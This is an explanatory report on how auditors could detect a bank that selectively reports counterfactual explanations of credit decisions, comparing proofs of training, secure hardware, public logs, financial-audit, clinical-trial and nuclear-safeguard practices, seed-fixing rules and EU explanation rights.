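A proof of training shows that a hidden model came from running a public training algorithm on hidden, committed data. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain that existing versions start from the data and a random seed and prove each training step, so the work grows with the number of steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the field as only beginning to formalise such proofs and build prototypes.

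The most relevant example for a bank is XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof of training for it. The program checks that every question in the finished trees was the best one available given the data, without repeating the training. It also replaces ordinary computer arithmetic with arithmetic that rounds the same way on every machine, which removes one reason an honest rerun can fail. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of standard XGBoost.

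For large language models, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove a form of further training that takes relatively little computation, leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider full proofs of training impractical for such models, and cite Kaizen, an earlier system for neural networks, as an example of how demanding such proofs are. Their own method proves how a finished model performs on test data, without proving how it was trained.

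| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKBoost | A whole training run on 30,001 credit card records | 100 trees, up to five questions deep | 22 minutes, with 61 GB of data exchanged |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| zkLoRA | One step of further training on one example | 13 billion weights | Up to 249 seconds, plus up to 554 for commitments |
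| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of the finished model | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Proving a thousand training steps with Kaizen would take more than ten days. The largest zkLoRA figures add up to about 13 minutes per example, or nine days for a thousand examples. The zkLLMPoT figure comes from benchmarks of the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer.

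The main difficulty for an auditor looking for withheld runs is what the proof covers, rather than how long it takes. Melissaris and colleagues define the guarantee to mean that anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which the algorithm yields the model. A proof therefore shows that the model was trained this way, or at least could have been. It does not show that the bank trained no other model, so a bank that trained 50 models could pick its favourite and spend 22 minutes proving only that one.

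### Honest training on chosen data

Proofs of training also stop fewer manipulated models than the suggestion by Yadav and colleagues implies. They consider a provider who adds a term to the training objective that rewards harmless-looking explanations. A proof that the bank used the standard objective would rule this out, but the bank can often get a similar result by choosing the data. It could delete the column for sex, keep the one for relationship, which largely reveals sex, and train with the standard objective. The proof would be valid, and sex would never appear in LIME's explanations.

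Luck and colleagues describe attacks in which the provider knows the auditor's test data, forges training data to suit it, and then trains on the forgeries exactly as the rules require. One resulting model could pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy, yet was right less than 30% of the time on new cases of the same kind. They examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. The weakness is that these schemes certify behaviour only on a fixed set of test data; their cryptography still works.

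*ZKBoost* notes that a provider can add proofs about the data, such as a proof that the data came from an approved source. Without such a check, a training proof generally depends on the assumption that the data are genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, and its threat model excludes a provider who freely chooses or forges the dataset.

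Luck and colleagues' remedy is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. Liang and colleagues' protocol follows the same principle. The developer first commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test cases, and the developer proves the result. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes another option, checking fairness on the queries that customers actually send.

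An auditor could use this order to test Alice's bank. After the bank commits, the auditor picks random pairs of records that differ only in gender, and the bank proves its decision on each record. The number of models the bank discarded does not matter, because the test measures the one in use. But the test covers only the model's decisions, so the auditor still would not know which explanations the bank had seen and left out.

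The bank also has to agree to this. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that cryptographic audits typically need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of extra computation.

### Secure hardware

Hardware can provide similar evidence without a mathematical proof of every operation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what runs there through remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and data and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The outsider then compares the fingerprint with the one expected for the declared program. Remote attestation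 is only as reliable as the hardware, the list of expected fingerprints and the manufacturer.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran tests this way on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to save memory. The model produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor. They give the cost as 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost on an ordinary processor without the protected area. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support secure computing.

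A bank could run almost any explanation program in such an environment, including DiCE random, with a seed chosen jointly as in ExpProof. Attestation would then show that this program, model and seed produced this explanation. The protected area in Schnabl and colleagues' design starts each user session with empty memory and keeps nothing afterwards. That protects users' privacy, but it also leaves the environment with no record of earlier runs. If the bank chose the seed itself, it could run the environment a thousand times and show an auditor only one attestation.

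Hardware with a permanent record would do better. *Right to History* (2026) mentions an earlier design called Attested Append-Only Memory, in which the trusted part of a system keeps a log that can only grow. If every run had to add an entry before returning a result, the device could produce a complete list of its own runs. This would come close to proving that nothing else was done on that device, but the bank could still experiment on another computer and use the secure one for the run it wanted to show.

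### Append-only logs

A public log can extend the record beyond one device. Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator can show that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying only about 20 hashes. The size of the model hardly matters, because the log can store a hash of the model instead of the model itself.

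*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) explains that such a log exposes changes, deletions and reordering as long as outsiders keep the earlier roots. Otherwise, the operator could rebuild the whole log and publish a new root. The system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) records the root on a blockchain to prevent this.

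These checks protect entries after they are made. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system for recording how models are made, in which the log contains what software on the producer's side submits to it. A run that nobody submits leaves no gap in the log. The log therefore proves that certain things were recorded and have not been removed since, but not that the producer did nothing else.

The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging, so an attacker has to log a fraudulent certificate to use it, and the log can then expose it. A bank has no such reason to log an explanation it intends to withhold.

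Logs can still fix some of the weaknesses in ExpProof. If the bank has to publish its commitments in one public log, it cannot secretly show different ones to different customers. Applicants could also log a fingerprint of each request, including their random number, before the bank responds. Auditors could then see which requests went unanswered and count how often the bank had asked people to start again.

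A log of commitments also makes it possible to prove a sample of the results instead of all of them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider of a language model commits to the model and attaches a commitment to each response. An auditor later chooses random responses that the provider must prove. The provider needs to store only about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models. A bank could do the same, but the sample would come from the explanations that customers received, so it could never include one that the bank had withheld.

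### Proving that no better explanation exists

A proof can cover only data that the prover has committed to, and a bank that ran its program in private has not committed to any data from those runs. But an auditor may not need to know about those runs if the bank can prove that none of them could have found a better explanation.

In the earlier example with 12 features, the bank's explanation changes two features, and only 468 single-feature changes could be sparser. If the bank has committed to its model and to sparsity as its ranking rule, it could prove in zero knowledge that the model refuses all 468 altered applications. No run of any method on that model could then have found a sparser explanation. None of the systems described here does this, but ExpProof covers a small network's output on 300 altered records in little more than a minute, so 468 should be feasible. Bob could not have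 produced such a proof for Alice, because his model accepts her when only her gender changes.

The time needed rises quickly for longer explanations. To justify one that changes three features, the bank would have to cover more than 100,000 alternatives. If the time grew in proportion to the number of alternatives, the proof would take between six and seven hours per applicant.

Ties need a separate solution. If changing either income alone or gender alone would have reversed the decision, the two explanations are equally sparse, and the bank could truthfully prove that nothing ranks above the income explanation. Alice and the bank could use the key they choose together to pick one of the two features at random, which would give her an even chance of learning that her gender mattered.

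## How do other fields check that a record is complete?

The proofs and logs described so far cover only the runs a bank puts into them. Financial auditors, medical researchers and nuclear inspectors also depend on records written by people who may prefer to leave something out. All three groups have learned to check whether anything is missing separately from whether the reported items are true.

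### Two directions of testing in a financial audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, sorts the claims a company makes in its financial statements into five categories, two of which matter here. Existence or occurrence means that the recorded assets and debts are real and the recorded transactions took place. Completeness means that the financial statements include every transaction and account that belongs in them.

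Suppose a furniture maker's ledger lists three unpaid bills at the end of the year. One is from a fabric supplier that an employee invented to pay himself. Nobody has entered a delivery of steel legs in the ledger, either.

| Bill | Amount | In the ledger | Delivery note in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | €12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Varnish | €8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fabric | €5,000 | Yes | No |
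| Steel legs | €9,000 | No | Yes |

The ledger shows debts of €25,000, but the company owes €29,000, because the ledger includes fabric that never arrived and omits steel legs that did. An auditor can find the fabric error by vouching, which means starting from the ledger and looking for the document behind each entry. Even vouching every entry would miss the steel legs, because they have no entry to check. The auditor can find them by tracing, which means starting from the delivery notes and looking for the matching ledger entries, though tracing alone would miss the fabric.

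The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, tells auditors who are looking for omitted items to sample from a source that contains them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales or payments made after the end of the year for unrecorded purchases. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), on audit evidence, testing recorded debts is not relevant when the auditor suspects that some are missing. Taking a larger sample of recorded items does not help. The PCAOB gives the example that asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company left out.

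Rerunning Bob's program is a form of vouching, so it cannot reveal a run he left out. Auditors use the term "reperformance" for independently repeating a procedure that the company's staff carried out.

### Evidence from outside the company

Tracing can fail too, because the warehouse also belongs to the furniture maker, and a manager who wanted to hide the debt for the steel legs could throw away the delivery note. The PCAOB therefore ranks evidence by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. Auditors who use a list the company produced must test whether the list is complete or test the company's controls over it. They may ask the staff whether anything is missing, but the answer is not sufficient evidence by itself.

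The steel supplier knows about the debt and wants the money. An auditor can write to the supplier and ask what the furniture maker owes, a procedure called confirmation. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets out how to do this so that the company cannot interfere:

- The auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply directly.
- The auditor considers whether the outsider has a reason to give a misleading answer.
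- If a third firm passes the messages on, the company must not be able to override that firm's safeguards.

When auditors ask a supplier to confirm how much a company owes it, they can state the amount in the company's ledger and ask the supplier to agree, or they can leave the amount blank for the supplier to fill in. Blank forms may provide more reliable evidence, but fewer people return them. Auditors who write to a company's bank about its cash should also consider asking about loans and guarantees, which may not appear in the accounts they received.

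### Registering a clinical trial before the results are known

Medical researchers can select results much as Bob does. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital, each at several points in time. If the drug does nothing and the researchers test 14 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 51% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. They could then report only that one.

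Registration is meant to prevent this. Before a trial begins, the researchers make a dated entry in a public register, listing the outcomes they plan to measure. They name one or more primary outcomes, on which they will mainly judge the treatment, and list the rest as secondary. Readers can later compare the published article with the entry. According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016), medical journal editors made prospective registration a condition of publication in 2005, but many trials remained unregistered or were registered late.

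Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared planned and reported outcomes for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They took the planned outcomes from the original protocol where one was public and from the register entry otherwise. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, that were not identified as such.

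Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Some editors objected that researchers can have good reasons to change a plan, but the team had counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. Editors also objected that register entries are often vague or out of date. This objection has some merit, since for one trial the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

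*Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* also found vague entries. Only 44% of the primary outcomes registered for COVID-19 trials stated both how and when the researchers would measure them. Where a comparison was possible, 45 of 102 published outcomes differed from the registered ones, and the researchers justified none of the differences. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers journals on digestive and liver diseases, found a major discrepancy in 27% of 285 trials. The most common was measuring an outcome at a different time from the one registered. A bank that registered "DiCE, ranked by sparsity" without a seed or tie-break would have similar room to change those details later.

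Someone also has to make the comparison. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could do it themselves, but it took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

### Trials that disappear

A register can also reveal trials without published results. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* followed 544 registered trials and found results published in any form for 382. Without the register, few outsiders would have known to look for the other 162.

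But the register is incomplete too. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combines 19 earlier studies, estimates that the share of published trials with a register entry rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Researchers can count the published trials that have no entry, but to learn of a trial with neither an entry nor an article, they would need some other source, such as a funder's records.

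Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, had such a source in the grant records of a US government institute that funds research on heart disease, so they could look for the results of every large drug or supplement trial the institute had paid for. They mainly wanted to know whether results changed once researchers had to register their trials. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

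Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to make that measure their primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, compared with 57% of the earlier trials. This fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from choosing their outcome afterwards.

It does not prove it, and Kaplan and Irvin say explicitly that their design cannot show cause and effect. Many other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute became more closely involved in running the trials. Their tables suggest two further reasons for caution:

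- "Registered" here means registered before publication. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the US register, so the researchers could not have registered them there at the start.
- The trials measured different things. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a treatment can improve without preventing heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the 25 later trials had a primary outcome of this kind.

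Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period show much smaller differences. In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, 67% of trials registered in advance had positive results, against 73% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, although the data are also compatible with a sizeable effect. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, a study of acupuncture trials, the figures were 53% for registered trials and 56% for unregistered ones. These comparisons can't settle the matter either, because researchers who register may differ from those who don't, and registration will have little effect on results if researchers switch outcomes anyway.

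So there is good evidence that registers help outsiders discover selective reporting, and much weaker evidence that they deter it.

### Correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian nuclear material to build them. Each state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration. The IAEA distinguishes verifying correctness, which gives assurance that nobody has diverted the declared material, from verifying completeness, which gives assurance that the state has no undeclared material.

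A nuclear inspector who visits only declared sites may confirm that all the declared uranium is there but not discover an undeclared factory elsewhere. This became an urgent problem in 1991, when the International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Four years later, the agency's governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, according to a timeline by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

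The IAEA maintains that its standard agreements with states already give it the right and the obligation to verify that their declarations are complete (IAEA, 2013), but some of the measures it wanted required additional legal authority. In May 1997, after a reform effort called Programme 93+2, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a model for an additional agreement with states. According to the IAEA, states that accept it have to describe all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle, from raw material to waste, and give inspectors wider access. The expanded declaration is still the state's own account, but the wider access lets inspectors compare it with what they find at places they didn't routinely inspect before.

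The agency's conclusions reflect how much it could check. For some states it concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For others it draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material in the State has remained in peaceful activities", as quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024*. The agency can draw the broader conclusion only if a state has the additional agreement in force and implements it faithfully, but having the agreement does not guarantee the conclusion. In June 2022, among the states for which the agency had a tailored inspection plan, 70 had both the agreement and the broader conclusion and 37 had only the agreement, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Even the broader conclusion rests on what the agency calls "credible assurance", which is less than proof.

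An auditor who has rerun Bob's program could use the narrower wording and say that Bob's declared runs were correct. To use the broader wording, the auditor would need some way to look for undeclared runs.

The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how openness can benefit a state. If the agency can conclude that the state's declarations are correct and complete, it can consider inspecting the less sensitive parts of the state's nuclear industry less often. But the wider access depends on the state's consent. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Iran began applying the additional agreement provisionally in 2016 and stopped in 2021, after the United States had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran.

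### What could reveal an undeclared explanation run?

Testing completeness in all three fields requires evidence that the declaring party does not control. The steel supplier keeps its own accounts, and nuclear inspectors can take their own measurements. The trial register is a weaker case because the researchers write the entry themselves, but they cannot control its date or whether the old version stays public after they change it.

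For explanation runs, the nearest equivalent of a delivery note is a computing log. Many computer systems can record each program that starts, with the time and the user. An auditor could pick entries from this log at random and ask Bob to show the matching runs in his report. This would be tracing, whereas a rerun is vouching. If Bob's own team keeps the log, however, the auditor faces the same question about whether the log is complete. A log kept by an outside cloud company would be better evidence, provided Bob cannot switch it off or delete entries.

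IAASA warns that some electronic records may become irretrievable after a certain period, so auditors may have to do the test while the records still exist or ask the company to keep them. An auditor who arrives a year after Alice's refusal may find that the relevant logs are gone for ordinary reasons.

Billing records last longer, and the cloud company has its own reasons to keep them accurate. Suppose a bank refuses 50,000 people a year and declares one explanation run for each. At ten seconds per run, this takes about 139 computing hours. Trying 20 runs for everyone would take about 2,780 hours, and the bank would struggle to explain a bill that large if it rented the machines only for this purpose. Under the rules for confirmation, the auditor should ask the cloud company directly and leave the number of hours blank for the company to fill in.

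With a faster program, the evidence largely disappears. At a tenth of a second per run, 20 runs for all 50,000 people take 28 hours. Bob also doesn't need to search for everyone. If he reran the program 19 more times only for the 1,000 applicants whose first explanation looked awkward, he would use 32 extra minutes of computing over the whole year. He could do that on a laptop, so no outside company would bill him for it.

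The best records might come from an outside supplier of the model. Some lenders may buy their credit scores from another firm and have no copy of the model. One run of DiCE random with its default settings would send the supplier at least 2,000 queries. If the supplier's records showed 40,000 altered versions of Alice's application, an auditor would have good reason to think that Bob had run the program up to 20 times. Bob could get around this by training a substitute model on past decisions, using it to search for a convenient seed, and running only the most promising seeds on the real model. The auditor would also have to consider whether the supplier wants to help, since it may depend on the bank's fees or share the blame for a discriminatory model.

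### Why the comparison breaks down

The omitted debt for the steel legs can be discovered because the supplier is waiting for the money. Eventually the furniture maker will pay, and the payment will appear in its bank account, or the supplier will complain. Patients, doctors and often a funder know about an abandoned clinical trial. A secret nuclear programme needs buildings, equipment and material that has to come from somewhere. When Bob discards a run, nobody else is waiting for it, and nothing that happens later has to reveal it.

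Financial auditors look for errors large enough to distort the accounts as a whole, and can tolerate many small omissions. But a single run withheld from Alice may be the one from which she would have learned about gender. Even a perfect count of Bob's runs would therefore be of limited use to her unless he also had to keep the results, because a count of 20 could mean that he was searching for a convenient explanation or that the program crashed 19 times.

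What belongs in a complete record of runs is also less obvious than what belongs in a set of accounts. Accountants have detailed rules about which transactions to include, but nobody has agreed whether a bank should list test runs on invented applicants, runs that stopped halfway, or experiments made before it chose its model. A bank could leave all of these out in good faith, and an auditor who found them in a log could not call them omissions without a definition fixed beforehand.

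Having a third party do the runs would avoid some of these difficulties. An outside firm could hold a copy of the bank's model, choose the seed after Alice's application arrives, run the declared program once and send her the result directly. It would know exactly how many runs took place on its own machines. As with the jointly chosen key in ExpProof, Bob's private runs would still go unrecorded, but they would no longer help him choose Alice's explanation. The firm would have to keep the model and the program fixed between audits, since Bob could otherwise use his private runs to choose new ones.

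## Which rules would limit selection, and what does the law require?

An auditor can rarely find discarded runs afterwards, so Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting a provider's choices before it sees any results. No single rule removes all of these choices. A provider can still train several models under a rule about seeds, or try several seeds under a rule about ranking.

### Seeds fixed in advance or drawn in public

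Hinns and colleagues want policy, rather than the provider, to set the seeds. The simplest version is a list published in advance, such as seeds 1 to 10 for every applicant. A bank bound by this list cannot try other seeds after seeing Alice's explanation and then report the result it prefers.

If the bank knows the list of seeds, it can still test seeds 1 to 10 on past applicants before it settles on a model. A public draw would make this harder. A regulator could draw a number every evening, and each bank's program would combine it with an applicant's reference number to produce her seeds. The bank could not know the seeds beforehand, as with the jointly chosen key in ExpProof.

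The bank has to fix its model and assign the reference numbers before the draw. If it assigned the numbers afterward, it could try one after another until the explanation suited it. Even if it follows both rules, it could have chosen a model that rarely reveals gender under any seed.

### A ten-seed report instead of one chosen run

Hinns and colleagues also suggest combining the results of several seeds. To see what this adds, suppose Bob's model is a scorecard that gives one point for every €1,000 of income, three for every year worked and 18 for being male. Alice is 16 points short. The search may raise her income by up to €15,000 and her years of work by up to five. Ten runs of DiCE random might give these results:

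| Seeds | Changes that would have led to acceptance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7, 9 | Male | 1 |
| 3 | Male, €4,000 more income | 2 |
| 8 | Male, €9,000 more income | 2 |
| 5 | Male, three more years of work | 2 |
| 1 | €10,000 more income, two more years of work | 2 |
| 6 | €14,000 more income, one more year of work | 2 |
| 10 | €8,000 more income, four more years of work | 2 |

If Bob may report a single run with a seed he chooses, he can declare seed 1. Alice then hears about income and work, and rerunning the procedure with that seed reproduces the explanation.

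A fixed ten-seed report would give her the top-ranked explanation and the number of runs in which each feature changed. When explanations are ranked by sparsity, the top one changes gender alone. Gender changed in seven runs, income in five and years of work in four. An auditor could check the report with ten reruns.

The report needs counts because counterfactuals such as changing Alice's gender and raising her income have no useful average. Feature attributions are easier to average, and averaging ten independent SHAP runs reduces the random error to about a third of a single run's.

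The protection depends on who chooses the seeds. In this example, three runs in ten hide gender. If Bob could list any ten seeds, he would need about 33 runs to find ten that hide it. If the seeds had to be consecutive, he would need about 240,000 runs on average, which would take less than seven hours at a tenth of a second each. The search becomes impractical only if the same seeds have to work for many applicants, or if someone else draws the seeds.

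Ten seeds are also too few to reveal uncommon explanations reliably. If gender changed in only 10% of runs, a ten-seed report would miss it 35% of the time. It would take 29 seeds to bring that below 5%.

### Compute budgets and ties

A compute budget limits how long each search can run. If the provider states the budget in model evaluations instead of seconds, it can no longer blame a slow machine for failing to find an explanation.

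The provider can still choose an evaluation budget small enough to miss the change that reveals gender. Suppose each evaluation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that change. A search with 1,000 evaluations finds it 63% of the time, and one with 5,000 finds it more than 99% of the time. The budget also applies only to a single run, so it does not limit the number of runs.

A ranking rule with few ties removes the choice among equally good explanations, but the tie-break can hide a feature. Suppose the search may now raise Alice's income by up to €20,000. She would get the loan with €16,000 more, so changing only her income ties with changing only her gender under sparsity. The bank breaks the tie by distance, counting a change of gender as 1 and scaling income so that the whole range, say €100,000, also counts as 1. The €16,000 rise then counts as 0.16. No change within the income range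 can count as more than 1, so gender can never beat income in such a tie. Hinns and colleagues also warn that this kind of scaling favours changes to numerical features.

It would be safer to make the bank report every tied explanation. In Alice's case, that would add one sentence to the letter.

### Exact optimisation

A random search finds an explanation that works, while exact optimisation finds one and proves that no other ranks higher under the ranking rule. For Bob's scorecard, this takes only a few sums. With the original limits, the largest permitted increases in income and years of work are worth 15 points each, so neither alone closes the 16-point gap. Being male is worth 18 points, so gender is the only feature that could have reversed the decision by itself.

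More complicated models need a solver, a program that can rule out large groups of candidates at once. A model built from decision trees, for example, only compares income with certain thresholds. All incomes between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same decision if nothing else changes, so the solver can treat them as one case. It can also discard any group whose best possible member would rank below an explanation it has already found.

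Exact optimisation limits selection more than fixed seeds do, because the best explanation stays the same however many times the bank runs the procedure in private. Exact optimisation is not always practical, because its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

The result also depends on which changes are permitted. Raising the income limit from €15,000 to €20,000 was enough to produce an alternative to gender as an explanation. An exact method therefore needs limits that the bank cannot adjust after seeing the result, although the bank still chooses the model.

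### Domain standards and what they cost

Hinns and colleagues would like each high-stakes field, such as banking, to agree on standards for the ranking rule, the permitted changes, the types of model, the counterfactual methods and the form of the report. A bank bound by such a standard could not switch its ranking rule from sparsity to distance to avoid an explanation it dislikes. It could still choose its training data and any model of a permitted type.

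But a standard can also make a poor procedure compulsory. If a banking standard included the tie-break described above, every bank would report income whenever income and gender tied. An auditor would find no breach, because all the banks would be following the rules. A standard that barred changes to gender, because applicants cannot act on them, would keep gender out of the explanations even when there was no tie.

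A fixed method is also easier to prepare for. Slack and colleagues could build models that misled LIME and SHAP because they knew how those methods probe a model, and a compulsory method would give every bank the same knowledge. The banks would probably also help write the standard, since they know the field best.

Some of this is avoidable. A standard could require one search limited to things the applicant can change, which would give her advice, and another with no such limits, which would help her contest the decision. Auditors could also keep the right to use methods outside the standard, so that a model trained to mislead one method would also be tested with others.

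### Who should do what

Hinns and colleagues give separate advice to four groups:

- Developers of explanation software should let users control every seed and keep hidden randomness to a minimum.
- Explanation providers should make their results strictly reproducible and disclose the complete specification, including all settings and compute budgets.
- Auditors should rerun the declared procedure where possible and test how much the results change with other seeds and settings.
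- Regulators should agree on specifications for each field and expect providers to follow them.

The advice to the first three groups mainly makes conformance easier to check. Hinns and colleagues remind auditors that a provider could appear to follow it perfectly while leaving out the seeds it discarded. The advice to regulators does more to prevent selection, because it takes choices away from the provider.

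### Should post-hoc explanations play any part?

Bordt and colleagues doubt that better rules can fix the problems with post-hoc explanations, which a separate program produces after the model has made its decision. They consider such explanations unsuitable wherever the provider and the recipient have opposing interests.

One reason is that there are still many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit data, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person using a common type of complex model. Standardising the explanation method would not be enough, because explanations also depend on the exact model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who received the same prediction from both. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model still worked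 when tried on another.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can check the explanations does not need them. To confirm that the explanations are related to the decisions, the examiner must be able to query the model. With that access, the examiner can test the model for discrimination directly, using independent data and a measure of fairness that the bank did not choose. They therefore advise examiners to ignore the provider's explanations.

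This is good advice for an examiner who wants to know whether a bank discriminates. It helps Alice less, because she cannot query the model and wants to know about her own refusal. Bob's explanation showed her what to change before applying again, even though he had selected it, and statistics about thousands of applicants would not have done so. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion that such explanations are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings therefore seems too strong for counterfactuals.

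They are right that no explanation method is uniquely correct, but a rule need not be uniquely correct to stop a bank from choosing its own method. Any of several reasonable rules would do this if someone other than the bank picked one beforehand. This only partly answers their point about ambiguity, because the bank would still choose the model.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes restricting the models themselves. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short scorecard, is simple enough for people to follow directly. Rudin argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it would be identical to the model, and that simple models are often just as accurate for tabular data with meaningful features. One such model predicts rearrest about as accurately as the commercial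 COMPAS system, using a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences. Anyone who reads the rules can see that sex affects the prediction. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

The argument about simplification does not apply to Bob's counterfactual, which was exactly true. Rudin's remedy could still have exposed him, because his scorecard plainly shows the 18 points for being male, but only if someone saw the scorecard. A bank could keep an interpretable model secret and send out selected counterfactuals as before. If several scorecards were equally accurate, it could also pick one that uses relationship instead of sex.

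Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. They also accept that requiring such models might hold back innovation.

### The EU right to an explanation

When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, it was unsettled whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The leading case is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

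The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the organisation used. The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

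The words "actually applied" matter for anyone who declares one procedure and uses another. In this case, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the real assessment and why that differed from what it had told the customer. But the procedure it had to explain was the one that turned her data into a credit rating. The judgment does not address how an organisation picks one explanation from many, or require it to record the alternatives.

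It could still cause difficulties for Bob, because his model used Alice's gender and she could not have learned this from an explanation about income and work. On this reading, his explanation is inadequate however many runs he discarded, and a court could establish that from the scorecard alone. The duty is less useful when a model has 100 features, because a bank could list them all without telling the applicant which ones decided her case.

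The individual therefore gets little more than explanation-only access. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive much more:

- the formula behind the score;
- the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value;
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

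The Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must give any information that it considers a trade secret, or that includes other people's data, to the data protection authority or the competent court, which decides how much the individual may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. In principle, an authority could obtain full procedural access and ask for discarded runs, but it would get them only if the bank had kept them.

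These rules may change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under negotiation after the related changes to the AI Act became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law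 does not already provide the same right.

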